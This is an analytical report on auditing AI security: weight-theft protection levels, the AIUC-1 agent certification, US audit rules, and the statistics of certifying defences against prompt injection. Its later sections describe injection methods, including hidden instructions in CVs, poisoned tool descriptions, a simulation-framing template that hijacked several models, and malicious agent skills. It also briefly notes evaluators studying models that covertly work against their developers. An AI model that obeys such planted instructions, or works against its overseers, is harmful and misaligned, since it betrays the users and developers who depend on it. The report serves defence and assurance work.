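A frontier developer could pay for a test as large as an OC3 operation, which costs up to $1 million. It could probably afford the $10 million for OC4 as well, but money wouldn't give its testers all of a state's capabilities. A state may know of flaws in common software that nobody else has found. It can also wait years for a spy to get hired, or extort an engineer, which testers can't legally do. No test can directly confirm that a developer would withstand a state's best operation, partly because outsiders don't know what that operation would look like.

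The auditor can get around some of this by assuming that the state has already succeeded at something:

1. The developer builds a copy of its weight servers, with worthless numbers in place of the weights.
2. The auditor disables one of SL4's four independent layers of defence, or gives the testers the passwords to it.
3. The testers try to get the numbers out.
4. The auditor restores that layer and repeats the test with each of the others.

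If the testers succeed after defeating even one fewer layer than they should have faced, the layers weren't independent and the developer isn't at SL4. If they fail every time, the auditor still doesn't know whether a state could break several layers at once.

A design review can cover attack routes that testers can't try. Reviewers might notice that the same administrator controls two supposedly independent layers, so one bribe would defeat both. They can also find limits that slow any attacker, whatever their skill or resources, such as a cap on outbound data. An auditor can measure the cap by sending data as fast as the link allows, but also has to check that nobody has tampered with the device that enforces it and that a thief couldn't carry the weights out on a drive.

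RAND says a developer at SL5 "could plausibly claim" to thwart most of the strongest operations. An auditor could reasonably confirm that this claim is plausible, but not that it is true.

### AIUC-1 and the certification of agents

OWASP's lists have no pass mark, so an auditor can't fail a company on them. OWASP's verification standard is easier to audit. AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), goes further because companies can have their agents certified under it. AIUC-1 draws on MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's list for language models and ISO 42001, according to a press release from Schellman (2026), the first audit firm AIUC authorized to use the standard.

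Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing, counts 51 requirements in AIUC-1, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. They cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. Two organizations share the work of certification:

- An accredited audit firm reviews how the company runs its agents, once a year. Sensiba (2026), another of these firms, says that auditors examine production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same kind of audit.
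- AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts before it issues a certificate, and repeats the technical tests at least every quarter.

The audit firm therefore checks controls, while AIUC tests a limited form of resistance to attack. A certificate is evidence that the agent coped with AIUC's attacks at the time of testing. It doesn't specify a class of attacker, so a ministry couldn't use it to tell whether an agent would withstand an attack by an intelligence agency.

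For the email customer, the auditor's most useful check would be to tell the assistant to write to an address the customer hasn't approved and see whether the mail system blocks the message. A working block stops the message even when an injection has completely fooled the model. How often injections fool the model is a statistical question that is much harder to settle. An auditor can check permission limits on agents, like the bandwidth cap on weights, without being as clever as the attacker.

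AIUC's independence is a weaker point, because it issues the certificates, runs the tests, accredits the audit firms and is also in the business of insuring agents. Insurance might make it stricter, since a careless certificate could lead to expensive claims, but AIUC also gains when more companies want certificates. It supervises its auditors to some extent. For example, it observed Sensiba auditing Cresta, which sells AI for customer service, before Sensiba received full accreditation. The company seeking a certificate still chooses which agent to submit and which firm to hire, so a buyer should check that the certificate covers the agent on sale.

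*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, has joined AIUC to offer a certification for AI systems and agents. The certification pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over matters such as security. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a full launch is expected in early 2027, after a pilot. This may improve the audits of controls, but AIUC's choice of attacks to test with will matter at least as much.

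### Audit rules that name no security standard

Lawmakers and the White House have asked for audits without settling which security standard auditors should use.

| Source | Who faces an audit | What the auditor assesses | Security standard named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | Apparently none; developers write their own frameworks |
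| California AB 1405 | Nobody, by itself; it regulates auditors | Depends on the audit | None |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed voluntarily | Whether the companies' controls work as intended | None |

In Illinois, the audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise. Auditing standards govern how auditors work, not how well a developer must protect its weights.

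To assess a developer's security, the auditor has to look at the developer's own safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the subjects the framework must address. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. A developer that promised SL2 and achieved it might therefore pass, while one that promised SL4 and reached only SL3 might fail, even though its weights would be safer.

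California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules, and their licensing board investigates complaints about them.

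An earlier version of California State Assembly's *AB 1405* defined a covered audit as one that a state law requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's frontier law nor New York's requires independent audits. If the final law keeps this definition, the registry may therefore have little effect on frontier security at first.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord of September 29, 2026. Under it, an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor would therefore be checking controls against each company's own intentions. The controls concern dangerous capabilities, alignment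 and models that hack other systems, and the accord doesn't mention weight theft or prompt injection. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The companies could therefore hire auditors a month before there are standards for them to apply.

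OpenAI has named four evaluators and cited the accord as one reason. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. This work is valuable, especially after the intrusion into Hugging Face, but none of it is mainly about whether an outsider could steal the weights. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise under the accord without anyone checking how well the weights are protected from theft.

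### Secrecy, fees and scarce expertise

RAND accepts that companies have security information they can't responsibly share with outsiders. Giving it to auditors is safer than publishing it, but every auditor with a copy becomes another target for attackers.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) found in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that developers restrict access to their models for security reasons, which leaves outside evaluators without the information they need. The risks they list include model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work is over. Their remedies include giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. Google supported the project, and developers benefit from limits on access, but the advice is standard security practice.

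A security audit should be easier to contain than an evaluation of a model's behaviour, because the auditor can inspect the defences around the weights without reading the weights. The auditor could examine records and settings on the developer's premises without taking copies away. But if SL3's rule on suppliers applied to auditors, many audit firms would have to improve their own security before they could start work.

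Illinois requires that auditors get unredacted versions of the material developers publish, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This deals with part of the secrecy problem, because a public report can then leave out sensitive details as long as it states which systems and attacks the auditor examined.

The developer also usually chooses and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, Illinois bars any other financial interest between them and bars fees that depend on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has one. California's final law bans auditors from seeking a job with the developer while they work on its audit. An earlier version would have banned them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. A regulator could reduce the pressure further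 by assigning auditors or limiting how many years in a row one firm can serve.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different audits. She also warns about firms that audit controls they helped design. Her own firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right about the accord's text.

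Qualified people may be the hardest thing to find. Sensiba said in November 2026 that only a few firms had accreditation for AIUC-1. Desai says that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither skill makes someone competent at everything. Auditing SL4 would also require people who understand state espionage, many of whom work for governments and can't easily discuss what they know.

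### One audit or several

A single audit of weights and agents would expose the developer's secrets to fewer outsiders and save work on shared controls. Sensiba says companies can pursue several AI certifications in parallel because the controls overlap, particularly on governance and data security. One auditor with access to everything would also be more likely to notice that a coding agent has credentials for the weight servers.

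Under a unified standard, one audit firm would need expertise in espionage, data centres and prompt injection, and few have all three. Perhaps a dozen developers have weights that a state would spend millions to steal, so a small group of specialists with security clearances could audit all of them. There are far more deployers, and most need someone who can check an agent's permissions and run standard attacks. If every auditor had to be qualified for both jobs, deployers would wait years for an audit or get a superficial one.

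When a developer pays its own auditors, they have a conflict of interest. Separate audits of model weights and applications wouldn't remove it, because the developer could hire the most lenient firm for each. A combined audit would be a larger contract, so the auditor would have more to lose by reporting bad news.

A frontier developer would probably do best with one lead auditor, who collects the shared evidence on staff, logs and approvals, and separate specialists for weights and agents. The lead auditor should also be responsible for testing whether a hijacked agent can reach the weights, since each specialist might otherwise leave that test to the other. The audit report should give separate results for processes, controls and resistance, because a developer could do well on the first two and still have its weights stolen.

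A shop with one email assistant needs much less. Even an audit of the assistant alone might cost more than the assistant saves, so the shop could instead run a standard set of checks on the assistant's permissions and keep the results for anyone who asks.

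## Whether a defence against prompt injection can be certified

A shop that checks its assistant's permissions learns how much damage an injection could do. Many buyers would rather have a certificate that injections don't work on the product at all. Nobody can honestly issue one, because prompt injection has no general fix and may never have one. A certifier could still confirm narrower security properties, at least one of which would have protected the email customer.

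### Why the flaw persists

SQL injection, an older attack, does have a fix. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type a command of their own and perhaps read the whole database. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

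A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The model may follow that line because nothing in the way it works distinguishes the recruiter's instructions from the text of the CV.

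Developers can train a model to put its own instructions first, or mark outside text so that the model is more likely to treat it as data. These methods help somewhat, but the underlying technology doesn't separate instructions from data. In tests for *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), marking untrusted text cut the share of successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 11.1% to 8.1%, but made no real difference for Kimi K2.5 (17.4% to 17.5%).

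David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He tells security teams to treat it as a risk that will remain, to beware of products that claim to "stop" it, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate that risk. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly agree. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, and Anthropic calls it "an active area of research". Both companies sell agents and would gain from sounding more confident, so I take these admissions seriously.

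### Success rates in 2026

The best models now resist most injections. Many of the published figures come from tests by the security company Gray Swan, which measures how often an attacker gets through at least once in a given number of attempts. The table combines results from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 with results from Gray Swan's newer public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

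| Test | Model | How often attackers succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Same | Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan tracker, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| Same | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 5 | 13 of 40 scenarios; 4 with extra safeguards |
| Web browsing, 10 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 scenarios; none with extra safeguards |

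Anyone can download and run Nemotron, so a deployer that chose it for an email assistant would start from a much worse position than one that rented Gemini. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open model on the tracker.

The figures also change quickly. In the coding test, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026, and 0.56% against Opus 5 two months later. Anthropic says its tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try many times, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt.

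The largest public study gave attackers similar advantages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts.

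Defences that look perfect in their designers' own tests have a poor record. According to Dziemian and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) shows that adaptive attackers can easily get past defences with a reported failure rate of zero. When NIST tested agent hijacking in early 2025, it likewise found that newly written attacks succeeded far more often than those already in the test set.

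Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports a more recent example from a commercial product. An outside firm tested a setting of Anthropic's coding tool in 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. An independent researcher then tried his own attack, which worked about 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a tester sends the email assistant 300 hostile emails and none of them works. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. This 1% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the bound.

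A 1% attack success rate is high for software that reads email from strangers all day. If each hostile email has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, assuming that attempts are independent. The next table shows what larger tests would establish under the same assumption.

| Clean attempts in the test | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 real attempts, at the bound | In 1,000 real attempts |
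|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

Automated tools can easily make 30,000 attempts, but they are unlikely to be independent attempts. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research on tools that find one working trick, such as telling the agent it has already finished the user's task, and then reuse it with new wording.

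If the 300 hostile emails were ten tricks, each worded 30 ways, and the wording made no difference, the tester would in effect have run only ten tests. The upper bound on the share of such tricks that work would be about 26%.

Published results show that attempts aren't independent. The table compares the measured rate after repeated attempts with the rate that independent attempts would produce. The figures for Opus 4.5, an older model, come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

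| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |

The measured rates are lower because successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios, while other scenarios resist almost every attack. In Anthropic's coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Scattered at random, those successes would have hit about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they hit only 13. Customers whose assistants resemble one of those 13 scenarios are at greater risk than customers whose assistants resemble one of the other 27, but they can't tell from an average rate which group they are in.

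Clustering also makes it unclear how much a clean result proves. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted all 1,290 attempts in the browsing test. The upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.2% if every attempt counts as a separate test, but about 2.3% if each of the 129 scenarios counts as one test. A certificate should give the second figure, or at least specify which one it uses.

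An attacker who adapts creates a worse problem, because the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. In Heaton's example, all 720 of the outside firm's attempts failed, which implies an upper bound of 0.4% on the attack success rate, or 4% if the 72 scenarios are the right unit. The researcher then used a different kind of attack, which worked most of the time, so a larger sample of the firm's kinds of attack wouldn't have helped.

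Once an attacker finds an attack that works, the earlier failures don't matter. In the Gray Swan competition, one template that told the model it was in a simulation worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A tester who hadn't thought of that template could have recorded thousands of failed attacks and certified an agent that the template would have hijacked.

### Four things a certificate could state

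A certificate can be accurate about prompt injection if it specifies exactly what the certifier checked. The table lists four possibilities for the email assistant.

| What the certificate states | What the customer can rely on | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant resists a fixed set of known attacks | Someone who copies a well-known attack will probably fail | An attack outside the set |
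| Attackers succeeded at a measured rate, with a stated effort | A rough comparison with assistants that faced the same test | A more skilled or more patient attacker |
| The design limits the damage | A fooled assistant still can't send private mail to a stranger | Harm that the assistant's permissions allow |
| The supplier has a process for finding and fixing failures | Someone keeps looking for weaknesses | A weakness that nobody has found or fixed |

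The FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards is a good template for testing against a fixed set of known attacks, although it covers users who try to jailbreak a model for help with weapons or hacking, not text hidden in emails. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built it from 67 techniques, such as role-play and encoded text, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They ran 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 assembled by experts. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse.

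Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the experts' combinations yielded 385 and 231. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test separates weak safeguards from stronger ones, and a model that fails it lacks defences that other developers already use. Timm and colleagues say that passing doesn't make a model secure, partly because they left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target's answers, and a determined attacker would use those methods.

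They also estimate that finding a jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both are well within the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest attackers, so the cost of an attack might connect tests of models to RAND's attacker classes. For models where they found no jailbreak, they give a minimum cost, but it assumes the attacker uses their method, and a cleverer attacker might pay much less.

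A fixed set of tests also goes out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which means those tests no longer show which of two good defences is better.

A measured failure rate is more informative if attackers can adapt and the certificate describes their effort. The certificate has to give the number of attempts and scenarios, the model version, and whether the usual safeguards were on. Otherwise, suppliers will choose the test conditions that make the rate look best. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's own figure for that model, which implies a failure rate of about 2.9%. Nobody can compare this with Anthropic's 2.0% without knowing how hard each set of attackers tried. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5,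 covered only known attacks on one part of the product.

The certificate should also state how attacks were judged to have succeeded. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, 19.6% of attack runs succeeded according to an AI judge, but 15.4% according to a set of fixed rules.

A supplier can also lower the rate of successful injections by making the assistant less useful. According to Help Net Security, a filter called PromptGuard blocked most injections in one test by discarding every document it flagged, but the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16% of the time. The certificate should therefore report how often the assistant completes its tasks under attack.

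Because models and attacks change quickly, an attack success rate should include the date it was measured and probably shouldn't be valid for more than a few months. Regular testing is feasible. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Gray Swan has held its competition repeatedly since late 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues plan new scenarios for each round.

A certifier can also accept that the model will sometimes be fooled and check whether the design limits the damage. The simplest such design denies the assistant one of the "lethal trifecta" of capabilities. CaMeL, a more elaborate one, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use. If a stranger's email supplies the address for a reply, the software can refuse to send private mail there. The Frontier Model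 Forum calls this guarantee deterministic because it doesn't depend on a model recognizing the attack.

David C recommends a rule, from an online discussion, that a model should have no more privileges than a person has while it reads that person's text. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. An auditor can check this rule as they would other permission limits, by trying forbidden actions.

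These designs can block legitimate work. For example, an assistant that can write only to approved recipients can't answer a new customer. People can approve exceptions, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through such requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight.

Design limits also prevent only the harms that someone thought to name. In one scenario from the Gray Swan competition, a hostile email makes an assistant mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, even though the assistant has sent nothing to anyone. A certificate that private mail cannot leave would be true but wouldn't cover this harm. The certifier should list the specific harms that the design prevents, and the customer should check that list against the harms it fears most.

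A certifier could examine a developer's process for testing its models. OpenAI, for example, trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, so that the company can find and fix weaknesses before a wide release. This process is useful and, unlike a fixed set of attacks, can keep up with new ones. As with ISO 27001, though, a certificate for the process wouldn't show how well the product resists attack.

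An auditor of such a process should ask how many different attack techniques a supplier has found and fixed, not how many attacks, because the number of attacks can be misleading. The researchers in the Help Net Security article let two automated tools attack the same small model, then retrained one copy of it on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. At worst, new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The supplier should also employ human testers, since Anthropic says they consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

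The limit on damage is the most useful of these to the email customer, and I would make it the core of any certificate for agents that can do serious harm. Resisting a fixed set of known attacks is a sensible entry requirement, since there is little excuse for failing it. The certificate should also give the measured rate and the date of measurement, without setting a pass mark. The rate matters most where design limits can't help, such as when a misleading summary is itself the harm.

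### The SL5 Standard's screening requirement

The SL5 Standard shows how hard it is to write a requirement for an unsolved problem. Under AC-4(15), the systems that screen outside data "must resist adversarial bypass attacks". In the same paragraph, Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection an open research problem, and SL5 is meant to defend against the most capable attackers in the world. No developer can currently meet this requirement as written.

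There is a good case for requiring screening anyway, because models would otherwise read unscreened text until screening was perfected. SL5 is a target for 2028 or 2029, and the draft also requires developers to invest in detection research, so the requirement could create demand for something that doesn't exist yet. Imperfect screening still catches copied attacks and forces a spy to spend time on new ones. Even with a poor detector, the staging area gives the developer a single place to add better ones later. If hostile text gets through, the attacker still has to overcome the signed code, confined experiments and bandwidth cap.

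The main objection to the requirement is how auditors would apply it. An auditor who applied "must resist" strictly would fail everyone. Auditors would more likely accept any reasonable effort, so a developer with a mediocre filter would get the same mark as one with an excellent filter. The draft adds to this risk by letting each developer set its own detection thresholds after a risk assessment. Some buyers would then believe that a developer at the highest security level could resist adversarial attacks, because it had been marked as meeting a requirement to do so.

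Human review, under AC-4(9), doesn't fully solve the problem either. People review data that the detector flagged, could not classify clearly or failed to process. They can find false alarms, but they never see a hostile document that the detector passes with high confidence. Reviewing a random sample of the passed data would help only a little. If one document in 10,000 were hostile, a sample of 1,000 would contain no hostile documents about 90% of the time.

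Setting the detector to flag more would overwhelm the reviewers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ten million documents, reviewers would have to read 100,000 harmless ones. The draft allows for this by letting developers review only a sample of the quarantined data.

A better test would be for an outside team to plant hostile documents of its own in the incoming data, including some that use new techniques, and count how many get through. The standard could then replace the single requirement with three:

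1. All outside data stays in the staging area until screening is complete. An auditor can pass or fail this.
2. The developer reports what share of the planted documents its detectors missed, and the share has to fall over time or the developer has to explain why. This has no fixed pass mark.
3. A model that has read hostile text still can't reach the weights or send data out of the network. An auditor can pass or fail this too.

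Thiergart and colleagues already have most of the material for the first and third, and they ask readers to suggest alternatives to detection, including changes to the architecture. The main change would be to stop asking auditors to confirm that detection is robust. A similar choice about wording arises in other standards that cover attacks on AI, such as the draft European standard prEN 18282.

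### How an unsolved part would cap a merged grade

If a merged grade equals a company's lowest score in any area, an unsolved area such as prompt injection limits the grade of every company that must be scored on it. That limit depends on how the standard defines success against injection.

The most natural definition would copy RAND's levels, so that an agent at SL3 could likely withstand injections by a crime syndicate with ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million. Participants in the Gray Swan competition, which lasted three weeks and had a prize pool of $40,000, broke all 13 models. Far more than ten people took part, but one person was responsible for all the attacks based on the simulation template, which worked on nine models. That attacker is closer to RAND's amateur or lone professional than to a syndicate.

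The competition gave attackers information they would normally have to find out themselves, and newer models are harder to fool. Still, I doubt anyone could show that the model in a current agent withstands an SL3 attacker if the agent reads strangers' text.

Suppose a developer has earned a 4 for protecting its weights and also sells an email assistant with well-designed permissions. The table uses invented scores to show how much depends on the definition.

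| What the standard asks of the assistant | Assistant's score | Merged grade |
|---|---|---|
| The model resists injections by each class of attacker | 1 at most | 1 at most |
| The design limits the damage, whoever attacks | 3 | 3 |
| The product has a filter for hostile inputs | 4 | 4 |

Developers would object to the strict definition, because no amount of work on their weights would raise their grade. The standard's writers would then face pressure to adopt the lenient definition, which gives everyone a respectable grade from which the email customer learns almost nothing. The middle definition avoids both problems, but the merged grade of 3 would still hide the stronger protection of the weights.

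The strict definition would do less harm if weights and agents were graded separately, because a low agent grade wouldn't lower the weights grade unless the agent could access the weights. Customers would also learn from the low agent grade that they shouldn't rely on the model to recognize an attack.

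## How fast threat catalogs and security levels are revised

A test for prompt injection can go out of date within months, while a building that keeps out foreign spies takes years to plan and construct. Opponents of a single standard could argue that it would be revised only as fast as its slowest part, so updates to the rules for agents would be delayed by the rules for buildings. The record partly supports them, because some formal standards do change very slowly, though mostly for reasons unrelated to model weights.

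### How often each document changes

The table gives the average time between full versions, except for ATLAS, where it counts every update.

| Document | First issue | Later versions | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | June 2021 | 17 more updates by October 2025; monthly since spring 2026 | 3 months, now 1 |
| OWASP list for language models | August 2023 | November 2024; August 2026 | 18 months |
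| OWASP list for agents | December 2025 | None yet | None yet |
| RAND's levels | May 2024 | None yet | None yet |
| SL5 Standard | March 2026, as a draft | None yet | None yet |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | January 2026 | None yet | None yet |
| NIST SP 800-53 | February 2005 | Five full revisions, the last in September 2020; smaller releases since | 3 years |
| PCI DSS | December 2004 | Full versions in 2010, 2013 and 2022; smaller ones between and since | 6 years |
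| ISO/IEC 27001 | October 2005 | 2013 and 2022 | 8.5 years |

MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website with 30 techniques. By September 2025 it listed 66, and the longest gap between updates was seven months (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has changed to monthly releases.

OWASP's edition names make its lists look newer than they are. TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025) dates the 2025 edition to November 17, 2024, so that edition was current for more than 20 months.

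EN 304 223, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. Its 13 principles run from secure design to the end of a system's life, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements* (2026).

Four of the nine documents have never been revised, including both on weight security, so it is too early to tell whether security levels for weights change more slowly than threat catalogs. Formal standards aren't always slow to change. NIST revised SP 800-53 three times between February 2005 and August 2009, an average of once every 18 months. OWASP has revised its list for language models at the same rate. The seven-year gap between NIST's revisions came later, when the catalog was longer and many more organizations depended on it.

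### Poisoned tools, from first report to formal standard

An agent learns what a tool does from a description that the tool's maker supplies. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in that description. Suppose the email customer connects its assistant to a free calendar tool whose description includes an instruction to copy all outgoing mail to a certain address. The customer may never see the instruction, because the interface often shows users less of the description than the model receives. The attack can work even if the assistant never uses the calendar, because the model reads the descriptions of all its connected tools together.

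The security company Invariant Labs publicly warned about this attack in April 2025. The table shows what followed. Its dates for ATLAS entries come from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalog's data file.

| Date | Step | Months after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2025 | OWASP's agentic list covers poisoned components under supply chain vulnerabilities | 8 |
| January 15, 2026 | ETSI announces EN 304 223, which addresses indirect prompt injection | 9 |
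| Late January 2026 | ATLAS adds the publishing of poisoned agent tools | 10 |
| March 30, 2026 | ATLAS adds an entry for tool poisoning itself | 12 |
| July 31, 2026 | ATLAS adds an entry for poisoned descriptions, which cites Invariant's warning | 16 |
| October 14, 2026 | ISO publishes 27090, which addresses prompt injection | 18 |

The date in late January is an inference from the entries numbered just before and after.

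ETSI's formal standard predates the first of these ATLAS entries but is much less specific. CADE lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks it addresses, but not poisoned tools. A requirement to guard against indirect injection arguably covers a poisoned tool description, because the description is hostile text from outside, but it wouldn't cover a tool whose code is hostile. In MITRE's example, an email tool sends each message as requested but secretly blind-copies the attacker. The model follows no hostile instructions in that case, so a defence against injection wouldn't detect the attack.

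*AI Security Standards in Q1 2026* reports that attackers uploaded at least 1,184 malicious skills (packages of instructions and tools for agents) to a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent in January and February 2026. The figure needs some caution because the paper is an unsigned working paper. If it is right, large-scale abuse began within ten months of Invariant's warning, just after OWASP published its list and at about the time of the first ATLAS entry.

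The order was reversed for attacks on an agent's memory. ATLAS had an entry on September 30, 2025, ten weeks before OWASP's agentic list, so one threat isn't enough to tell which catalog is usually faster.

### What causes the delays

The fast lists also take a long time to write. OWASP (2025) says its agentic list followed more than a year of research and review. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe thousands of comments, an expert review board, and reviews by national cybersecurity agencies. OWASP saves time at the end because its volunteers can publish as soon as they are satisfied. MITRE is faster still because it can add one technique without reopening the rest of the catalog. It now also writes rapid response reports on major incidents, so defenders don't have to wait for the next release.

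ISO and ETSI standards need formal approval from national bodies. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, and *AI Security Standards in Q1 2026* puts the start of its final vote in March 2026, seven months before publication. European standards, such as the draft prEN 18282, also go through a public enquiry, which gives people who have to follow a standard a chance to object. CADE notes that ETSI first published much of EN 304 223 as a Technical Specification, and that later approval by national organizations gave it a stronger status. Usable text was therefore available before the slower approval process was complete.

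Organizations certified under the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 had until October 31, 2025 to move to the 2022 edition. OWASP's lists need no transition period because nobody has to comply with them. According to OWASP, readers downloaded the 2026 list for language models more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, but downloading the list doesn't make an assistant any safer.

Construction is the only one of these causes that is specific to weights, and it affects compliance with a standard more than the writing of it. The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 and published its draft a year later, so its members wrote about as fast as OWASP's volunteers. But meeting the standard takes years, so Thiergart and colleagues began with buildings and chips. A developer can't influence a chip's design once the chip is finished.

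### Whether the slowest part would hold back the rest

A merged standard could be revised only as fast as its slowest part if its owner had to approve the whole document at once. At ISO/IEC 27001's usual pace of revision, for example, a requirement for AI agents that missed the 2022 edition would wait until about 2031, unless ISO amended the standard sooner.

But a large standard can be revised quickly and in parts. In August 2025, less than three months after an executive order called for changes, NIST added a few controls to SP 800-53, mainly to make software updates safer, and left the rest of the catalog unchanged. A merged standard that allowed partial revisions could update its tests for injection without changing its requirements for buildings.

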